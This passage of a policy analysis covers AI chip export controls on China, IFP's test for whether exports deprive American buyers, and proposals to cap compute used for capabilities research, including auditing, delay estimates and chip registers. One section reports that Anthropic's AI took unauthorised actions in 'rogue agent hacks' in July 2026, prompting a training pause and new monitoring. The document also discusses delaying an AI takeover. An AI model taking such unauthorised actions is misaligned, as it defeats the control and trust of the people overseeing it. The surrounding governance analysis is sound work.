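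Efficient methods are one likely explanation. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, or 57 days on 2,048 chips. Scarcity may have encouraged this efficiency, although American laboratories also have reason to save compute and can copy any method that DeepSeek publishes. V3 also shows that controls take effect slowly, because DeepSeek trained it on a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

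Another explanation is distillation, in which Chinese developers can train their models on answers from American ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation lets a follower benefit from some of the compute Anthropic used, so the follower needs fewer chips to catch up than a leader needs to advance. It would help much less if the American models stopped improving or their owners stopped selling access. A small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore weak evidence that China could lead with the chips it has.

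China still has many of the best AI researchers under export controls, but a shortage of chips limits how many AI agents can work alongside them.

Chinese companies can rent compute abroad, which makes access to chips look less important than it is. A Chinese model trained in Malaysia is counted as a success achieved despite export controls, although the company used the same Nvidia chips as its American rivals. If the November 2026 rule cuts off much of this compute, the following year will be a better test of how much chip supply limits AI development than the previous four years were.

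The trend in the gap will be more informative than its size. If China's compute stays at a fifth of America's, the formula gives a constant gap. If American compute grows 2.5 times a year and China's only 1.5 times, the gap lengthens by a little over two months every year. A steady gap of three months throughout 2027 would suggest that Chinese laboratories can keep making up for missing chips, or that they are still finding ways to get them.

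### Rules that put American buyers first

During a shortage, an exported chip may be one that an American customer was waiting for. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in 2025, would have made companies offer advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them to China. It didn't become law, but the H200 rule adopted its main idea, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which carries a press release from the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks.

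Under the H200 rule, the exporter must certify that a sale to China will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips. It must also certify that the sale will not use manufacturing capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for the United States. IFP notes that the protection covers phone processors and gaming chips as well as AI chips, but only if they are for use in the United States.

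The AI OVERWATCH Act would write similar conditions into law. In July 2026, Banks had it included in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The act would ban exports of the most advanced AI chips to China for another 18 months and prohibit blanket approvals for weaker ones. Before approving a licence, the Commerce Department itself would have to certify to Congress that the export would not reduce American supply.

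### The Institute for Progress test

The H200 rule includes no method for judging whether an export takes chips from American customers. IFP proposes a test that treats chips already in stock differently from chips still to be made.

Selling China chips that are already in stock deprives American customers only if any of them would buy the chips at the price offered to China. The evidence is mixed. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s. Yet the typical rent for an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4 during 2025. China's reported price was $27,000 per chip, against $30,000 to $34,000 on American websites, but large American buyers negotiate discounts that outsiders can't see. IFP finds only weak public evidence that selling the existing stock would deprive American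 customers, and wants the bureau to ask companies for their private orders and prices.

This test is strict because an export fails it if even one American buyer is willing to take the chips. Unless the bureau reduces the export only by the number that buyer would take, a buyer who wants ten chips could block the sale of 100,000, which would be hard to justify.

For new chips, IFP asks whether Chinese and American orders need the same inputs, whether at least one of those inputs is scarce, and whether American customers would otherwise get the chips made from it. It concludes that new H200s almost certainly met all three conditions in 2026. The H200 and the B200 use the same type of memory stack, so Nvidia can move stacks from one to the other without any change by its suppliers. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s is enough for 75,000 B200s. Because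 the B200 is much faster, the memory used in H200s would provide about 1.7 times as much computing power if it went into B200s instead.

IFP's best evidence on the third condition is that Nvidia shifted TSMC capacity from H200s to Rubin chips in March 2026. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s since January, but it stopped because China had not approved their import. CNAS quotes a person familiar with the decision as saying that Nvidia had to move on to "what it can achieve with certainty". The shift shows that the two products competed for capacity and that American customers, who had already ordered Rubin chips, were next in line. It does not show how the certification works, because Nvidia acted on uncertainty about sales and not on a refusal by the bureau. Later in March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that production for China was starting again.

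### Whether the rules slow the field

The effect on the world's total compute depends on which chips a government blocks. The table shows the effect of sending 100,000 H200s to China, using IFP's figure of 1.7 and counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent.

| Source of the H200s | Change in China | Change elsewhere | Change in world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stock that nobody else wants | +100,000 | 0 | +100,000 |
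| Existing stock that other customers would buy | +100,000 | −100,000 | 0 |
| New production that replaces B200s | +100,000 | −170,000 | −70,000 |

Blocking the export leaves usable chips idle in the first case, only moves compute between countries in the second, and slightly increases the world's total compute in the third. If Nvidia's 700,000 unsold H200s had stayed in storage permanently, the loss would have equaled about 3.5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

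The B200s given up to make 250,000 H200s in early 2026 would have had the computing power of up to 425,000 H100s. The world's net loss, equivalent to at most 175,000 H100s, is only about half a percent of the compute that the earlier projection adds in 2026. But for China, 250,000 chips would double a year's domestic supply. Export controls in a shortage therefore affect who has the compute much more than they affect the total.

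IFP's figures are upper limits, because they assume that memory makers can't produce any more and that memory alone limits the number of B200s. The H200 uses the older version of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, while the B200 needs a newer one. If Nvidia is short of the newer packaging, making fewer H200s won't allow it to make as many additional B200s. Some of the lost chips would have gone to other countries. If the United States received 75 percent of them, in line with its share of the world's AI compute, it would lose about 1.3 H100-equivalents for every H200 sent to China.

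The same reallocation began after the rule on remote access. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that operators of data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Any chips sold add to the buyer's compute. Data centres that lose their loans may never open, but AI chips are in short supply, so other buyers should take most of the chips meant for those data centres.

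Moving compute to American laboratories could even speed up progress at the frontier, since those laboratories have the most advanced models and can test ideas at the largest scale. But Chinese developers publish many of their models and methods, so if they have fewer chips, they may publish fewer ideas that everyone can use. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. In the long run, losing Chinese customers could also make TSMC and the memory makers expect less demand and build fewer factories, but that matters little while other customers are asking for far more than these companies can make.

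### Public computing for researchers

Rules that put American buyers first do little for academic researchers. The certification protects customers who have ordered chips, which doesn't help a university that can't afford them. The larger budget that CNAS wants for the National AI Research Resource would help researchers more directly.

The programme's $30 million for the 2026 fiscal year would have bought about 1,100 H200s at the price reportedly offered to China, before paying for servers, buildings or electricity. Those chips would have been less than 0.2 percent of Nvidia's unsold stock at the end of 2025. Buying 10,000 would have cost about $270 million, nine times the programme's budget. The government could have given academic researchers far more compute by buying unsold chips, without taking any new production from AI companies, provided no other customer wanted those chips.

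### Arguments for and against the controls

CNAS argues that in a shortage, every chip sold to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. It adds that a sale to a harmless Chinese company can still help the Chinese military, because the company then needs less of China's other compute, which leaves more for the military. CNAS favours selling chips to allies and democratic partners, partly because American companies need data centres there, and wants technology that verifies where exported chips are.

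McGuire's argument for keeping the controls depends on China's low output of AI chips. If Huawei can make only a few percent of what Nvidia makes, Chinese companies can't replace the chips they can't buy under the controls, and the difference grows with each new generation of Nvidia's chips.

Critics reply that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Huang called them a failure in May 2025 and said they had pushed China to develop its own chips faster. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, so he is not impartial, but James also says Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026. Guaranteed customers can give a Chinese chipmaker the money and experience to improve, even if its present chips are worse.

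The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Chinese chips can have most of the Chinese market and still be a tiny part of the world's supply, because the Chinese market has shrunk. The two sides disagree about how quickly China can expand production without the best foreign equipment and memory. If it takes a decade, the controls will limit Chinese compute during the years when AI may advance most, but if it takes three years, they will have delayed China only briefly and lost American companies a large market.

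China's own import limits weaken a common argument against the controls, that selling chips to Chinese developers would keep them dependent on American technology. Once the H200 became available, the Chinese government let in only a few, even though Chinese companies had ordered more than two million. It evidently puts its own chip industry ahead of ending the shortage quickly, and it would probably have supported that industry even without American controls.

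The controls also burden other countries. Protests from allied governments helped end the worldwide framework of January 2025, and under the November 2026 rule, companies in five countries must now apply for licences that American companies operating there don't need. Frequent rule changes add to the burden because chipmakers plan production many months ahead. The H20s that Nvidia couldn't sell in 2025 and the H200s it made in early 2026 used scarce manufacturing capacity and then sat in storage, which slowed everyone a little and helped neither the United States nor China.

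## Limits on how much compute goes into making AI more capable

Governments can limit what companies do with AI chips as well as who may buy them. A compute cap might apply to one training run, one data centre or a share of all the compute a company uses. Unlike a halt in chip production, a cap can slow the research behind new models while leaving customers with as much computing power as before, or more.

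Calls for such limits grew in 2026 as AI companies came closer to automating their own research. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the American government support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two months later, he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

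### Why compute suits regulation

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Large-scale AI development is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Compute is also quantifiable, and it is excludable because a supplier can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so regulators have few companies to monitor.

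Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, steer compute towards chosen uses and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress as one option, but they disagree among themselves about which options are desirable. They also warn that monitoring could concentrate power and expose private data and trade secrets, so they recommend exempting small amounts of compute. A UN brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), notes that compute is contested because some countries already restrict exports of key hardware.

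Outsiders can observe a company's chips more easily than how it uses them. Satellite images can show the size of a data centre, but not whether the company is using the chips to answer customers' questions or to test a new training method. A government that wants to limit only the testing needs records from inside the company.

### Measuring what a company's chips do

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, propose that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute. An independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would then limit the share used to make AI more capable.

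The company starts by logging every job on its chips. Each entry gives the type of chip, the hours used and the person or customer responsible. For a research job, the entry also includes the code and data, and links to any AI agents or further jobs that the job started.

Next, the company converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours. Suppose it uses 100,000 B200s for research and 400,000 H100s for customers. Research takes 20 percent of its chips but 38 percent of its computing power, because each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. Without the conversion, the company could meet a cap by giving its researchers the newest chips. The right conversion rate varies by job, because some jobs depend more on memory speed than on calculation speed, so the company also has to publish the rates it used.

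AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. This covers training models, running experiments to find better algorithms, preparing training data, and using AI models internally for any of these. They admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely.

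The broad definition makes it harder to pass off capabilities research as safety research. But it also gives a company a reason to avoid safety research that happens to improve its models, because that research uses up its allowance. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project had instead suggested requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish nearly all of its code and results. A company would gain little by hiding capabilities research in its safety research, because its competitors could use the results too. But it might also keep its best algorithms out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent and raise it to perhaps 25 percent if the arrangement worked.

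Finally, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be in the sample. If a tenth of this compute really went to capabilities work, the chance that the sample would include at least one mislabelled project is

1 − 0.9^30 = 96 percent.

If only 2 percent were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45 percent. In either case, someone would still have to recognise what the project was.

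The auditor has to confirm that the logged chips did the work the company claims and that the company has no other chips. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat. A company with a 15 percent cap might then be using 21 percent, if the error is measured as a share of all its compute.

The log has to include inference, which makes up a growing share of AI development. When a company's own agents write code for its researchers, the agents' chip-hours count as capabilities work. Serving customers normally doesn't count, but it does if the company trains on the results.

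### What a cap would change

The proposal gives an example of how a company might divide its compute with and without a cap. The percentages are not measurements of any real company, and the table applies them to an invented one with a million H100-equivalents.

| Use | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 640,000 | 190,000 |
| Serving customers, with results used for training | 20,000 | 10,000 |
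| Serving customers, other | 190,000 | 510,000 |
| Checking for misuse | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Other research, including safety | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 | 70,000 |

Capabilities work would fall from 66 to 20 percent of total compute, and customers would get about 2.5 times as much computing power. But they would wait longer for better models, as would anyone who might benefit from medicines those models would help discover.

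Capping the share of compute that goes to capabilities work reduces the amount at first, but the amount can still grow. If the company's total compute quadruples in a year, a 20 percent share grows from 200,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 660,000 that capabilities work used before the cap. Under a stricter cap of 15 percent, capabilities work would return to 660,000 in about 13 months at that rate, or 16 months if total compute tripled each year.

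A cap that applied equally to every company would also leave their ranking mostly unchanged, because a company with ten times as much compute as its rival would still have ten times as much for research. The cap would be hardest on a start-up with no customers, which would have to rent out most of its chips or leave them idle. Exempting small companies would avoid this and protect competition, but an exempt start-up with 150,000 H100-equivalents could then do as much capabilities research as a company with a million under a 15 percent cap.

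### The estimate of a one-year delay

In the blog post announcing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI does most of the work of improving AI. The delay is counted from an early date. A week before the post, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown.

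The AI Futures Project studies such policies with the AI Futures Model, a simulation in which AI takes over more and more of AI research. In August, the group used it to test a rule that would take effect once AI had fully automated software engineering. The rule gave 70 percent of compute to customers, 25 percent to published safety research, and 5 percent to capabilities work. The group assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so the rule effectively cut capabilities work to about 10 percent.

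A simpler calculation shows how a cap could produce a delay of about a year. It uses Tadepalli's formula from earlier, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Reducing the capabilities share from 66 to 15 percent leaves 0.23 times as much compute, and

0.23^0.45 = 0.51,

so research goes about half as fast. If the intelligence explosion would otherwise have come a year after the cap began, it now takes about two years, a delay of one year. If it would have come after six months, the delay is only about six months. Growth in the company's total compute would shorten these delays. They would be longer if the cap also left too few chips for AI agents that do research.

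Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place. The value of that year also depends on how the freed compute is used. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that can take compute for safety research from its customers, from capabilities research or from both. If AI development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, early safety research using compute taken from customers lowers the chance to 51 percent in the model. Under the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research, the chance is within one percentage point of that figure.

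In Gan's model, most of the benefit comes from extra compute for safety research and little from extra time. This result depends on how much safer AI becomes when researchers have more chips, which nobody has measured. If safety research depends mainly on people having time to think, a delay would help much more.

### If a cap ends suddenly

After a factory shutdown, AI companies have to wait for manufacturers to make the missing chips. A cap on use leaves the chips running in data centres, so if the cap ended overnight, the company in the example could move 460,000 H100-equivalents back to capabilities work within days. A sudden jump in AI progress is therefore more likely after a cap than after a supply shock. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a jump can happen only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if progress can then catch up quickly.

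Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a related objection to the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China. Under that plan, the two countries would pause software progress while building enormous amounts of compute. The compute could help make AI safer, but it would make the intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement broke down.

Raising the cap slowly would reduce this danger. Going from 20 to 66 percent over two years would add a factor of about 1.8 a year to the company's normal growth in research compute. But a government can do this only while it controls the cap, and it would lose that control if an agreement collapsed.

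### Other ways to set a limit

Other proposals limit different things, and some apply only once a danger appears.

| Approach | Who measures | What it limits | What triggers the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the capabilities share | Companies, checked by an auditor | Share of a company's compute | A starting date |
| Conditional reallocation | Companies and government | Risky kinds of automated AI research | A risk threshold, not yet set |
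| Waiting period | Companies, overseen by an agency | Use of a new model for AI research | A significantly more capable model |
| Cap on single training runs | The developer, checked by a regulator | Total FLOP in one run | A run that would exceed the cap |
| International chip register | Chipmakers, owners and an international body | Nothing by itself, but it supports other limits | A chip leaving the factory or changing owner |

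IFP proposes a conditional approach, in which governments prepare for a slowdown but don't start one yet. They would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move compute and staff to serving customers, developing applications or making AI safer. IFP also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, develop guidelines and receive at least $84 million a year.

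This does little harm if the danger never appears. IFP considers that possible because evidence that automation is speeding up AI progress was still mixed. Anthropic's own tests showed capabilities growing faster, but Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP also worries that a badly prepared government would respond to a crisis with something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

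However, the limit may come too late. The time horizon of AI models has recently doubled about every 129 days, so it would grow about sevenfold in a year spent agreeing on a threshold. A government would also have to judge how dangerous a company's research is, which is harder than counting chip-hours. The AI Futures Project notes that companies would press the assessors to find their AI safe, and that a government could use such judgements to punish a company it disliked.

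Yet the group accepts that rules based on a good assessment of risk would work better than a fixed share. Most of the delay from a fixed share comes while AI is still relatively weak. Rules that respond to risk can slow development later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research.

### Caps on single training runs

A cap on a single training run is easier to check than a cap on all of a company's compute use. The developer counts the run's total FLOP, and the regulator compares it with the limit. Publishing these totals could be a first step. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that AI companies already know how much compute they used to train each model and could release the figures immediately.

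But the limit weakens as algorithms improve. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 4.6 × 10^23 in three years. A hundred H100s could train it in about four and a half months at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier. To prevent anyone from training such a model, a government would have to keep lowering the cap until it covered clusters too small to detect easily.

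A cap on training runs also does not restrict other work, such as experiments and work done by AI agents. Anthropic has not published a total for each model, but its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If so, a cap at that level would not have stopped those models. Even limits on experiments may still allow many advances, since Barnett found that strict compute caps would have excluded only about half of past innovations.

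For these reasons, LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using training compute as a filter. A training run above the threshold would lead to closer examination of the model, while smaller companies and academic researchers would avoid the burden. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* combines a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a tax that rises as the company approaches that cap, and a cap on single training runs as a backstop. The tax would give a company a reason to use less compute well before it reached the hard cap.

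### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic slowed some of its own work before it announced any plan to pace development. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its AI took unauthorised actions in incidents reported in July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company used the pause to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which it trains models.

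On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project's model suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic kept doing research. During the six weeks, its researchers can test algorithms, prepare data and improve existing models, and they can use what they learn when the run begins.

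If Anthropic's compute grows fourfold and its algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a training run that starts six weeks later can use about 1.4 times as much effective compute. The new model arrives late, but it is about as good as any model Anthropic would have started training in January.

What Anthropic loses permanently is mostly the help that the earlier model would have given its researchers. If that model would have made research 6 percent faster than existing models do, having it six weeks later costs

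42 days × 0.06 = 2.5 days

of research. The 6 percent is an invented figure, but it shows how a delay of six weeks can cost only a few days.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls the unused improvements a "software overhang". These improvements could cause a jump like the one described above once training resumes, and other developers can steal or copy them in the meantime. To lengthen the delay, Anthropic would have to slow its research as well.

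Estimates for the other measures support the same conclusion. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
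| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| The same 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Waiting 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Waiting 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 15 percent cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

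A waiting period slows AI development more than a delay to a single training run does, because it slows every new generation of models. The effect is still limited, since researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates all come from the same group or rely on its model, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would prefer to combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, as AI does more of the research.

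### Chip registers and developers outside an agreement

A cap in one country does not bind developers in another. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could still afford to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Suppose American companies had to limit capabilities work to 15 percent of their compute while Chinese companies used 66 percent:

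- With nine times as much compute, American companies would still have about twice as much for capabilities work.
- With five times as much, the ratio in the 2025 supercomputer data, the two countries would be nearly equal.
- With a cap of 5 percent, American companies would have less than Chinese ones in both cases.

China could also concentrate its compute in one project, while American companies kept theirs separate. But slower American progress would leave Chinese developers with weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to copy. Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation with China. Lifland argues that making AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

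An international register of chips, one of the options Sastry and colleagues list, could support such an agreement. Chipmakers would record each advanced chip when it left the factory, and owners would report where it went. An international body could then compare the number of chips in declared data centres with the number made. If many were missing, it would have reason to look for a hidden site.

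A register that began in 2027 would at first cover only new chips, but in the earlier projection these would make up 61 percent of the world's compute after one year and 85 percent after two. Inspectors would have to find older chips in data centres, and smuggled chips would be the hardest to find.

Counting chips still would not show what they were being used for. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for checking this between countries are not ready. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably require countries to shut down data centres, with inspections and satellite monitoring to confirm that they stayed off. Customers would also lose access to AI, which would remove one of the main advantages of limiting only capabilities work.

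### Whether a chip shortage helps

A shortage makes a cap cheaper for companies, because customers are waiting for the computing power it frees from research. In the worked example, customers receive another 310,000 H100-equivalents, which would earn about $8 billion a year at late November 2026 rents, compared with $4.6 billion at the low rents of October 2025. Rents would fall if several large companies released chips at once. But if demand kept growing tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold, as Epoch AI estimated, customers would absorb a 2.5-fold increase in about ten months.

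Strong demand also lets companies expand research under a cap on its share of their compute, because they can buy more chips overall. Under a 15 percent cap, a company that wants 100 more chips for research has to add about 667 in total, which it can afford if customers will pay for the other 567. A cap could therefore lead companies to order even more chips than before, and research compute would grow with the total. A fixed limit in H100-equivalents would prevent this, but it would affect large companies most and would need to change as chips and algorithms improved.

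Scarce production makes new AI chips easier to register, because inspectors could today follow most of them by watching TSMC, a few packaging companies and three memory makers. But it also keeps older, unregistered chips a large part of the stock for longer. If yearly additions stayed at their 2025 level, chips made after the start of 2027 would be only about 45 percent of the stock at the end of 2028, instead of 85 percent.

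If more factories made AI chips, a register of the chips would be harder to run because inspectors would have more sites to watch. Inspectors could manage new factories inside the agreement, since these are large and take years to build. Factories in a country that refused inspections would be a bigger problem. Chinese companies make only a few percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, so a register that left them out would still include nearly all new chips. If China's output grew to rival TSMC's, that register would leave out a large part of the world's compute, and the United States could no longer count on a large advantage in chips while it slowed its own research.
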